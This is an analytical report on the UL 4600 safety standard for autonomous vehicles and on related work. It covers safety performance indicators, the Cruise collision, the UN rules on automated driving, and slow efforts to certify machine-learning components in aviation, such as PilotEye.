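The UL 4600 project began in April 2018, a month after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to Mobility Engineering Technology, a manager at Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began discussing a standard with Mike Wagner, chief executive of Edge Case Research, after Wagner gave a talk at a UL event. Philip Koopman, the company's chief technology officer and a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became the main technical contributor. The standards body, now called ULSE, dates the first draft to March 2019. A panel of 31 experts approved the first edition, which appeared in April 2020. UL published a second edition, with revised requirements for safety cases, on 15 March 2022 and a third in March 2023.

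In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) describe UL 4600 as having 13 core chapters of numbered clauses. Each clause lists prompts, the topics that a safety case may need to address. Each prompt is labelled mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended or "pitfall". The prompts include lightning striking a moving car and black tyre treads lying on fresh black tarmac. The scope text on GlobalSpec, a site that lists engineering standards, also includes several injured people hailing driverless cars at the exits of a building. Developers can leave out topics that don't apply to their vehicle. They then audit themselves, obtain an independent assessment and keep checking the safety case against what happens on the road.

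UL 4600 sets no numerical targets for pedestrian detectors. At its launch, Underwriters Laboratories said the standard prescribed no pass-or-fail criteria, road tests or acceptable levels of risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that this leaves the safety case's writers to define "safe".

UL 4600 treats machine learning similarly. Developers have to consider the effects of inaccurate, incomplete or biased training data, and of imprecise simulation models. They also need rates of missed and false detections, but *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) found that the standard does not specify testing methods. For the claim that a detector identifies people "irrespective of pose", a developer would therefore have to ask which poses the training data leaves out, but the standard would not help them decide how many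 pictures of crouching people are enough.

### Counting missed pedestrians

The most distinctive requirement in UL 4600 concerns safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as crashes, while leading indicators count earlier signs of trouble, such as unexpected emergency stops. Ratiu and colleagues note that UL 4600 does not allow a company to rely on lagging indicators alone.

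An SPI for the pedestrian detector might work like this, with invented numbers:

1. **Claim.** The detector takes more than half a second to find a pedestrian within 50 metres in no more than one encounter in 10,000.
2. **Measurement.** A car cannot report a person it has not noticed, so software checks the recordings afterwards. If the camera first recognised someone at 20 metres, the laser scanner's data may show that the person was already in view at 50.
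3. **Field data.** In one week the fleet records 200,000 encounters, of which 31 were late detections. The threshold allows 20.
4. **Check for chance.** If late detections are independent, a detector exactly at the limit would produce 31 or more in about one week in 75. The engineers should probably treat the breach as real.

The breach removes support for the broader claim that the car identifies pedestrians near crossings, unless another safeguard, such as radar braking, covers the same cases. According to Ratiu and colleagues, engineers should then look for the cause, and the company may meanwhile slow its cars, keep them off certain streets or take the whole fleet off the road. The company should then correct the software or training data and revise the safety case. If most of the 31 late detections happened at dusk, for example, the company could stop driving at dusk until it had retrained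 the detector.

A week without a breach shows much less, because a person in dark clothes isn't counted if neither the camera nor the laser scanner detects them. Companies also can't attach an indicator to every claim in a large safety case. Because software changes so often, UL 4600 requires companies to record which version produced each set of data.

### Research on the indicators

Ratiu and colleagues, some of whom work for companies in the Volkswagen group, noticed that UL 4600 gives many examples of indicators but often doesn't explain how they make a vehicle safer. They wrote out the missing argument, then raised 11 objections to it. One was that the world is too complex for any set of indicators to detect every failure of a safety case. Another was that a warning might come too late for anyone to act on it.

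The paper argues for monitoring the indicators themselves. For example, an alarm would go off if a crash happened without a warning from any lower-level indicator. This is a sensible way to learn from a failure, but someone may already have been hurt by then. The paper does not test the alarms on a fleet.

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, went further and calculated what a breach should do to confidence in a claim. Their example is a camera system for detecting traffic cones at roadworks, tested in a driving simulator. In development tests it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.7%. They divide confidence in the claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. With *r* successes and *s* failures,

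belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2).

The development tests give 0.956, 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. Herd and Heinemann raised the uncertainty before continuing because such a small value does not account for possible flaws in the data.

In operation, a monitor examines ten frames at a time. A frame fails if the detector misses at least half of the cones within range. If three of the ten frames fail, adding seven successes and three failures to the original counts would barely change the belief, from 95.6% to 95.5%. The method therefore adds a penalty, which moves belief to disbelief in proportion to the disbelief from the latest ten frames, here 3/12, or a quarter. If the penalty removes a quarter of the belief, confidence falls to about 72% and recovers only slowly as good frames accumulate.

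This works well as an alarm, but the 72% depends on how severe the designers made the penalty, so it does not estimate how many cones the detector finds. The threshold is also lenient, since a detector could miss four cones out of ten in every frame without breaching it. The method assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, but the misses of SMIRK, the Swedish braking system, came in clusters. Above all, the position of every cone is known in the simulator, while on a real road the company would first need a reliable way to find out what its cars had missed.

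Both papers study a question that came from UL 4600, which Herd and Heinemann credit with introducing SPIs to autonomous vehicles. This is good evidence that a list like UL 4600 can start research without funding it. The German economy ministry funded Herd and Heinemann's work.

GlobalAutoRegs (2026), an index of documents on vehicle regulation, summarises a European Commission presentation from October 2026 that tested whether two leading indicators predict crashes. The test used recordings from SHRP2, a large American study of human drivers, and included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

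A score of 0.883 is good, but crashes are so rare that most alarms would still be false. If the measurements for crashes and for normal driving follow bell curves of the same width, an indicator that catches 80% of crashes will also flag about 20% of normal driving. A driverless car may also give different warning signs from a human driver. A human driver may follow too closely when in a hurry, while a driverless car may fail to recognise a person whom any driver would see.

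### Where the questions about perception came from

Research on the detectors themselves has a weaker connection to UL 4600, partly because much of the influence went from the research to the standard. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017), Koopman and Wagner named the validation of learned systems on unfamiliar inputs as an open problem, more than three years before the standard's first edition. In 2018, they and other colleagues, including Pezzementi, added blur and haze to pictures to find out when person detectors failed. Koopman then became the main technical contributor to UL 4600, which asks developers to think about such conditions. His earlier research helped prompt the standard, and later stress tests of this kind continued work that had begun before it.

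The 2021 review of perception testing is more likely to have been influenced by UL 4600. It examined several standards, including UL 4600, and found that they require arguments about detecting and responding to objects but mostly leave companies to decide how to test this. The review gives this gap as its reason for surveying test methods, but because several standards share the gap, the influence can't be credited to UL 4600 alone. Some of the measures it covers separate dangerous errors from harmless ones, but the best-established measures mostly do not, and those came from ranking computer-vision algorithms on public data sets.

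An exception is the planning KL-divergence, which compares the car's planned movement given the detector's output with its planned movement given the true positions of objects, so an error matters only if it affects the plan. According to the review, ranking entries in nuScenes, a public competition on driving data, by this measure would have changed their order significantly. The measure is close to what a safety case needs, but it came from researchers who were already comparing algorithms, not from a safety standard.

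ISO 21448 is a strong rival to UL 4600 as a source of research questions. Engineers who follow it look for the "triggering conditions" that make a working system behave dangerously, such as a low sun that hides a cyclist, and try to reduce the number of hazardous scenarios that nobody has discovered yet. These tasks are easier to turn into a research project than a list of topics is, because a researcher can build a search method and count what it finds. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024), a survey of ways to find rare and difficult situations, cites ISO 21448 as the regulatory reason for the work. Burton started from the standard's idea of risk from "functional insufficiencies" in developing safety arguments about machine learning.

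Timing doesn't settle which standard mattered more, because the preliminary version of ISO 21448 came out only 15 months before UL 4600.

| Document | First published | What a developer has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | January 2019, in a preliminary version | Which conditions make a working system behave dangerously, and whether too many remain undiscovered |
| UL 4600 | April 2020 | Whether the safety case covers everything that matters, and whether it still holds in operation |
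| ISO/PAS 8800 | December 2024 | How to set requirements for an AI component, manage its data, analyse its failures and check it after release |

Carmakers and suppliers also raised some of the same questions independently. In their 2019 white paper, *Safety First for Automated Driving*, they extended the preliminary ISO 21448 to higher levels of automation. According to the 2021 review, they called for test scenarios to cover the operational design domain sufficiently and for companies to validate the equipment they use to replay recorded sensor data through new software. Research on scenario coverage or the credibility of simulation could therefore be a response to the white paper, ISO 21448 or UL 4600, and the dates alone aren't enough to tell which.

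ISO/PAS 8800 is too recent to have prompted most of this research. *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence*, a page from UL Solutions, which sells advice on the document, lists among its topics how to derive safety requirements for AI and how to build arguments that AI systems are safe. These topics overlap with UL 4600 and the later stages of AMLAS, and engineers may well use the documents together. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) treats ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for highly automated vehicles and uses UL 4600 to help close the gap.

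### Safety cases that outsiders cannot read

Developers have adopted the idea of a safety case more visibly than any particular test. Uber's self-driving unit published its safety case framework in July 2019, between the first draft of UL 4600 and the final text. ULSE reports that Waymo and the truck developer Aurora refer to the standard in documents about their safety cases, and that companies may use it as guidance without seeking certification. Companies can apply the standard loosely. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes it as "explicitly non-prescriptive" about design processes and safety methods.

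Aurora's framework, published in 2021, divides the claim that its trucks are acceptably safe into five parts: they are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. In 2025, Aurora announced that it had completed the safety case for driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston, and then began carrying freight without a driver. A safety case was therefore part of a decision to deploy, but the public framework omits most of the evidence for its claims.

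Some companies publish even less. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that PlusAI, which plans to launch driverless trucks in 2027, put its "Safety Case Readiness" at 93.4% for the first half of 2026. The figure may be useful inside the company, but outsiders can't tell from it whether the missing 6.6% is routine paperwork or the only evidence that the truck detects pedestrians at night.

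UL 4600 allows the independent assessor to be an employee of the developer. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, a set of unofficial answers by one of the standard's main contributors, explains that the assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. Experts on the development team can do the substantive technical review. The assessment report gives the degree of conformance but not the contents of the safety case, and the company doesn't have to publish anything. Koopman told Mobility Engineering Technology that when an assessor signs off, only the people in the room know about it.

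The contributor replies that nobody has to reveal technical secrets, which makes it easier for companies to take part. Koopman also encourages companies to hire an outside assessor. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, argued that a safety case should be a continuing process, not a way to earn a stamp of approval.

These are good reasons to keep source code and sensor designs private, but weaker reasons to withhold the thresholds for safety indicators or the number of breaches, which would reveal little about how a product works. Without these figures, outside researchers can't tell which claims companies find hardest to support, so they can't choose to work on them. Secrecy therefore weakens both public trust and the standard's influence on research.

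American regulators have paid attention to UL 4600 but have not required it. The US Department of Transportation had a seat on the panel that approved the standard, and the department's road safety agency, NHTSA, discussed it in a December 2020 notice on possible rules for driverless cars.

### The Cruise collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the robotaxi pulled over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

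A safety case could cover every part of this event and still miss the danger. Edge Case Research's introduction to the standard, presented by Fratrik and Nneji (2020), includes incidents and pedestrians among the subjects that a safety case should cover. An engineer could claim that the car moves out of traffic after a collision, and support this with hundreds of successful simulations. Moving would be right after most collisions, but the safety case would still lack a claim that the car has located the person before it moves.

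Better pedestrian detection as the car approached would not have supplied that claim, because a detector that recognises people standing in the road may not recognise a pair of legs beside the wheel. An SPI might have helped if Cruise had compared the software's classification of each impact with a human reviewer's. But impacts are rare, and those that leave someone under the car are rarer still, so the SPI might not have crossed its threshold before October 2023.

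Cruise has not published its full safety case, so outsiders can't tell whether it listed this hazard. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the collision, partly because officials accused it of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise then recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a crash. By October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA was considering a chapter on post-crash behaviour for its voluntary guidance.

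Koopman has since questioned the definition of a safety case, which UL 4600 borrowed from a British defence standard. The definition refers to "a given operating environment", which he contrasts in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (2025) with streets that change and that nobody can fully describe. UL 4600's safety performance indicators (SPIs) are an attempt to deal with change, but they only cover what somebody has thought to measure.

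### The United Nations rules

The United Nations has since made the safety case part of international vehicle rules. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted a framework for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. The framework includes a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale and a global technical regulation that also suits countries, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Manufacturers must show that their systems are at least as safe as a competent human driver, have an audited system for managing safety, and report on performance after launch.

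The draft UN regulation closely resembles UL 4600. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), described the safety case as the draft's "center of gravity" and noted that it set no numerical performance requirements. Under the draft, an automated vehicle's driving must not cause a collision, but manufacturers choose how to demonstrate this. UL 4600 may have helped make the approach familiar, but the UN work took about ten years, so it began before the standard existed. In one UN proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the documents suggested as guidance on safety performance indicators come from the engineering society SAE International and an associated industry group.

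The important difference is that an approval authority or a designated assessor, depending on the country, reviews the safety case, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This answers part of the criticism of UL 4600, because a company can keep its design secret but must still convince an outside reviewer. The UN text may not change much in the United States, where Sidley thought the government would almost certainly not write it into its own regulations.

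The UN rules also make the quality of testing a legal question, because manufacturers have to show that their simulations are credible. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a proposal from June that manufacturers document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools. Regulators will need a way to judge these documents, but they were still drafting guidance on evidence when they adopted the rules. In October, the European Commission listed generating evidence for safety cases among the matters that needed more work.

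Japan raised another problem at the same October meeting. Some developers now use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from camera images to decisions, which makes it hard to see how the car reached a decision or to find the cause of a crash. This design also undermines the usual way of dividing a safety case. A claim about how often the detector misses pedestrians makes sense only if the car has a detector whose output engineers can check, and a single model may not produce a separate output for detected pedestrians.

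## How long it took from a named gap to accepted evidence

Underwriters Laboratories wrote UL 4600 in two years, and no regulator had to accept it. Aircraft makers need regulators' acceptance, and they want a machine learning standard that the FAA and EASA will both accept, as both already accept DO-178C for conventional software. Work on one began in 2019 and is still unfinished.

### A standard still in draft

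EUROCAE and SAE International set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence in June 2019, according to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025*. Manufacturers, regulators and universities contribute to it. Its first task was to list the problems with existing standards. The terms of reference given in EUROCAE's *WG-114* allowed six months for this, but the committee took 22 months.

The result was SAE International's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a 61-page document known as the Statement of Concerns. The committee assessed whether the standards for aircraft systems, software and hardware suit machine learning. EUROCAE's *ER-022* (2021), the announcement of the European edition, calls the document a gap analysis and a list of concerns to address before anyone can produce a means of compliance. The list was mainly an agenda for the committee's own standard and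 came with no research budget.

Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise six concerns. The two familiar ones are that existing methods do not suit software specified by data and that requirements are hard to trace through a trained model. The others are whether the training data is sufficient, how to minimise unintended behaviour, how to explain a model's outputs, and how to connect a learned component to conventional systems. The last is difficult because if, for example, a neural network estimates an aircraft's position from camera images, every system that uses the estimate has to allow for an error that is usually small but occasionally large.

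Little of this was new in April 2021. The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), an industry research cooperative, had concluded in May 2020 that traditional methods were not enough on their own. AVSI's David Redman is now the committee's document editor.

The standard that followed is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Its drafters used a W-shaped process like EASA's and also drew on York's AMLAS guidance and the car standard UL 4600, so both have had some influence on aviation. In the draft, a "constituent" is one or more trained models together with the processing of their inputs and outputs. Developers follow new steps for its data, training and verification. Existing standards still apply to the aircraft system around it and to the software and hardware that run it.

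SAE members sent about 1,800 comments on a draft of the standard in a ballot that closed in April 2025, and EUROCAE invited public comments from 1 August to mid-September. EUROCAE had earlier listed publication for the end of 2025, but SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave March 2026 for a second ballot and June 2026 for publication. The annual report then gave the third quarter of 2026, and EUROCAE's working group page now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December. If the committee meets that date, the standard will have taken seven and a half years.

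EASA cited the draft standard in its November 2025 rule proposal. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that EASA's main worry about the standard was whether it would be ready in time to support those rules.

### What the first issue leaves out

The first issue covers only models that developers train on labelled examples and freeze before service. It stops at DAL C and excludes information security and human factors. These limits avoid some of the hardest gaps. Because the model is frozen, nobody has to show that it stays safe while it changes. Testers can compare its output with the labels, which they could not do with reinforcement learning. Excluding security sets aside hostile inputs, such as the images projected onto a runway in EASA's example.

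The committee presented the DAL limit as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology, but Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it had also failed to agree on guidance for levels A and B. The limit does not fully restrict how severe a failure can be. According to EUROCAE's annual report, a catastrophic failure that would require DAL A on a large airliner may require only DAL C on many light aircraft. The first issue could therefore apply to a learned component whose failure would destroy a small aircraft.

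Some gaps remain within these limits. The committee told the FAA that safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This definition is practical but leaves open whether the test data is representative. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the draft recommends processes for data quality and management, but they mention no new way to measure whether the data is complete.

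The committee's next documents on the topics it left out are mostly further lists of problems. EUROCAE plans to assess human factors and security concerns by the end of 2026 and to analyze the gaps for reinforcement learning by June 2027. EASA was waiting for the standard, but its draft guidance of June 2026 already covers reinforcement learning, which the standard does not.

### Still waiting for a first approval

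A company can seek approval without a finished standard, because both agencies can decide what evidence to require for each project. The best-documented attempt, apart from Recommended Cruise Level, is PilotEye, a camera system from Daedalean and the American avionics maker Avidyne. It uses a neural network to look for other aircraft, birds, gliders and parachutes, and alerts the pilot. According to Aerospace Testing International, it can detect a Cessna 172 at two miles and a 9-kilogram drone at a few hundred yards.

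Avidyne applied for approval in December 2021 at DAL C, with the FAA leading and EASA checking the results at the same time, as Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness* reports. The expected date has moved several times:

| Source of the forecast | Expected approval |
|---|---|
| Daedalean's own roadmap | 2023 |
| Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* | Early 2025 |
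| AIN (2025), an aviation news service | End of 2025 |
| Guillaume Soudain of EASA, in CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* | Possibly early 2026 |

CAPA does not name the traffic detection system Soudain was speaking of, but it was probably this one. Five years after the application, neither agency appears to have announced an approval.

AIN reported in 2025 that the regulators had completed two of four audits, each involving visits to Daedalean's offices. The four audits usually cover the plans, the development, the verification and the final product, in that order. If these audits followed that order, the regulators had not yet judged the test results.

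Avidyne has flown hundreds of hours with PilotEye, but flight testing alone could not provide enough evidence. By the formula used for cars, even 900 hours without a missed aircraft would show with 95% confidence only that the system misses fewer than one every 300 hours, and hours with no other aircraft nearby would provide no evidence about detection. The case has to rest largely on recorded images and on how Daedalean collected them, which raises the question of completeness again.

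The project may also have slowed for business reasons. ASDNews (2025) reported in December that Destinus had bought Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs and would speed up its defence work while continuing to develop civil products.

Another candidate is a system that warns of a runway overrun. Dubois wrote in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that such systems might be the first AI applications. In July 2026, AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* reported that EASA had approved one, following Brazil's aviation authority. But AIN says only that the system uses "predictive algorithms". Engineers can predict a stopping distance from speed, weight and runway length without any training data, so this approval can't count as the first for a learned component.

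EASA had expected faster progress. According to *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* (Dubois, 2024), Soudain said the agency's framework made a first certification possible in 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) mentions no approvals. It describes a September conference where EASA showed ten AI systems chosen from 50 entries, including a cockpit aid that helps crews compare options.

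The FAA's agreement with Collins on Recommended Cruise Level is the only documented case of either agency accepting a way to show that a neural network complies.

### Dates for five gaps

The table gives the main dates for five gaps as of December 2026. Brackets show the time since each gap was named. A dash means there is no public record of the step.

| Gap | Named | Research funded | Results published | Guidance changed | Evidence accepted |
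|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | April 2021 | May 2022 (13 months) | May 2024 (37 months) | March 2024 (35 months) | – (68 months so far) |
| Completeness of data | April 2021 | May 2022 (13 months) | May 2024 (37 months) | March 2024 (35 months) | – (68 months so far) |
| Robustness | April 2021 | May 2022 (13 months) | May 2024 (37 months) | March 2024 (35 months) | – (68 months so far) |
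| Runtime monitoring | August 2017 | April 2018 (8 months) | 2020 (about 3 years) | – | – (over 9 years so far) |
| Field performance | 2016 | – | 2026 (about 10 years) | April 2020 (about 4 years) | – (about 10 years so far) |

For generalisation, completeness and robustness, the gap is dated from EASA's first draft guidance, funding from the start of MLEAP, and results from MLEAP's final report. The date for guidance is that of EASA's second concept paper, which drew on MLEAP's interim findings. For runtime monitoring, the dates are those of DARPA's announcement of Assured Autonomy, Vanderbilt's contract and the detector Vanderbilt built. For field performance, they are those of RAND's study, UL 4600 and Waymo's 220-million-mile results. Accumulating that record took ten years, but Waymo had published smaller studies earlier.

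The empty cells under "Guidance changed" and "Evidence accepted" are inconclusive. Several frameworks require runtime monitors, but none of those requirements can be traced to DARPA's program, and the ASTM standard that Collins followed dates from 2017. Agencies also negotiate privately with applicants over what evidence to accept. Outsiders know about the Recommended Cruise Level agreement mainly because Collins has described it, and there may be other such agreements. On American roads, companies largely judge their own safety cases, so a company may have relied on field data in a decision that nobody else can examine.

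In four of the five cases, guidance changed before the results listed here appeared. The guidance mostly called for evidence that did not exist yet, so a change in guidance is a poor sign that a research problem has been solved.

The starting dates are open to dispute. York's 2019 survey listed the measurement of data coverage as an open problem, and if the count starts in May of that year, MLEAP's final report took 60 months instead of 37. Starting from the Pentagon's 2015 report would add more than two years to the interval for runtime monitoring. *Reluplex* addressed part of the robustness gap four years before EASA's draft named it. EUROCAE lists the Statement of Concerns under December 2020, but SAE lists it under April 2021.

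The cases in the table are also not all separate. One contract covers generalisation, completeness and robustness, and many of the same people and companies appear throughout. Soudain worked on the second Daedalean study and wrote EASA's concept papers. Darren Cofer of Collins worked on DARPA's program and helped write the account of Recommended Cruise Level. An Airbus company led MLEAP, and an Airbus engineer co-chairs the standards committee. If these people shared a view of what was urgent, several projects could have started at about the same time regardless of what was in the frameworks.

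### What set the pace

Dedicated funding made research start and finish sooner. DARPA had a contract in place eight months after announcing its program, and MLEAP delivered its final report two years after it began. Funding had less effect on acceptance. All four gaps with dedicated funding still lack a public approval, while field performance, which had no research program of its own, has the most evidence because companies were operating the cars anyway. Publication can also be slow. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* came out 21 months after the FAA-funded work behind it ended in September 2024.

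A fixed use case helped. EASA and Daedalean developed the W-shaped process around one landing aid, and the process became official guidance 21 months later. Collins and the FAA have agreed on the evidence for one altitude adviser. But PilotEye is also a single, well-defined product, so a fixed use case can't be enough on its own.

The obvious difference between the altitude adviser and PilotEye is criticality. At DAL D, a developer can avoid the DO-178C steps that don't work for machine learning, but not at DAL C. The projects also have different endpoints. Avidyne wants two agencies to approve a product, while Collins has so far reported only an agreement on method. Some of the difference in their timelines would therefore exist even if the assurance levels were the same.

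The kind of data probably matters at least as much. In principle, the slower algorithm that Collins replaced can label as many examples as a developer wants. If the function had five inputs and the developer divided each into 20 steps, the algorithm could label all 3.2 million combinations, so completeness is manageable. No algorithm can list everything that a camera might record in the sky, let alone label it, so completeness remains an unsolved problem for camera data at any assurance level.

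Most of the time spent on the late standard went on producing a draft that members could vote on, not on the consensus procedure that followed. Only 20 of the 90 months from the committee's start to the current target date come after the close of the first SAE ballot. Other EUROCAE groups give some idea of what is normal. One that began in 2024 expects to take until 2028 to revise the existing standard for airborne electronic hardware. Another, on hybrid-electric propulsion, began in 2019, like the AI committee. It published guidance on endurance testing in early 2024, and EASA recognised it as a proposed means of compliance about ten months later.

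Aviation companies and regulators seem to take four or five years to reach consensus even when the engineering is fairly well understood. The AI committee has needed two or three years more. The comparison is rough because motor endurance is a narrower subject, and engineers can test it by running a motor on a stand until it fails. Still, it suggests that both the consensus procedure and the subject itself slowed the AI committee.

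The best evidence on difficulty comes from a comparison within MLEAP. The work on generalisation and completeness had the same sponsor, team and deadline, so differences in money or procedure can't explain why the results differed. Testing a finished network gives a useful limit on its error rate only if the test pictures are representative, and the team found no direct way to measure whether they are. This is probably why neither gap has closed for camera systems, and another two years of funding might not have closed them.

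These comparisons can't show what would have happened if nobody had named the gaps, because no regulator left a similar problem off its list and tracked how fast research on it moved. Daedalean wanted to sell camera systems before EASA had published any guidance, so it would have needed some way to test them anyway.

### Closing a gap or narrowing the use

A developer may win approval because researchers found evidence for a claim that nobody could support before, or because the developer made a smaller claim. It is the first case if the new evidence supports the original claim, for the same function, in the same conditions and at the same assurance level.

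Most of the progress towards approval fails this test. Collins chose a function that pilots can ignore. EASA limits how critical a learned component may be, and the committee left levels A and B out of its standard. The safety claim for SMIRK, the Swedish braking system, covers only upright pedestrians. Each choice made the safety argument easier to support without adding support for the harder claim.

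Narrowing a system's use is often the right decision, because it lets a company put the system into service where a mistake does little harm, and it can produce operating data that no laboratory could. CAPA reports that EASA expects continuous safety assessment of the traffic detection system once it is in service, which would supply some of the missing evidence about rare conditions. A developer could then make a somewhat larger claim, provided that somebody can find out what the system missed, which is difficult when, for example, neither the camera nor the pilot noticed a glider and so there is no record of it.

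The difficulty comes when a company wants to widen the use again. Avidyne eventually intends to connect PilotEye to an autopilot to help avoid collisions. Daedalean's roadmap included a DAL B upgrade of its landing guidance that would control the aircraft in an emergency landing. The cameras, network and error rate might be the same as in the advisory versions, but a missed detection would be more dangerous. A pilot who gets no warning of a glider may still see it through the windscreen, while an autopilot that relies on the camera will not change course to avoid it.
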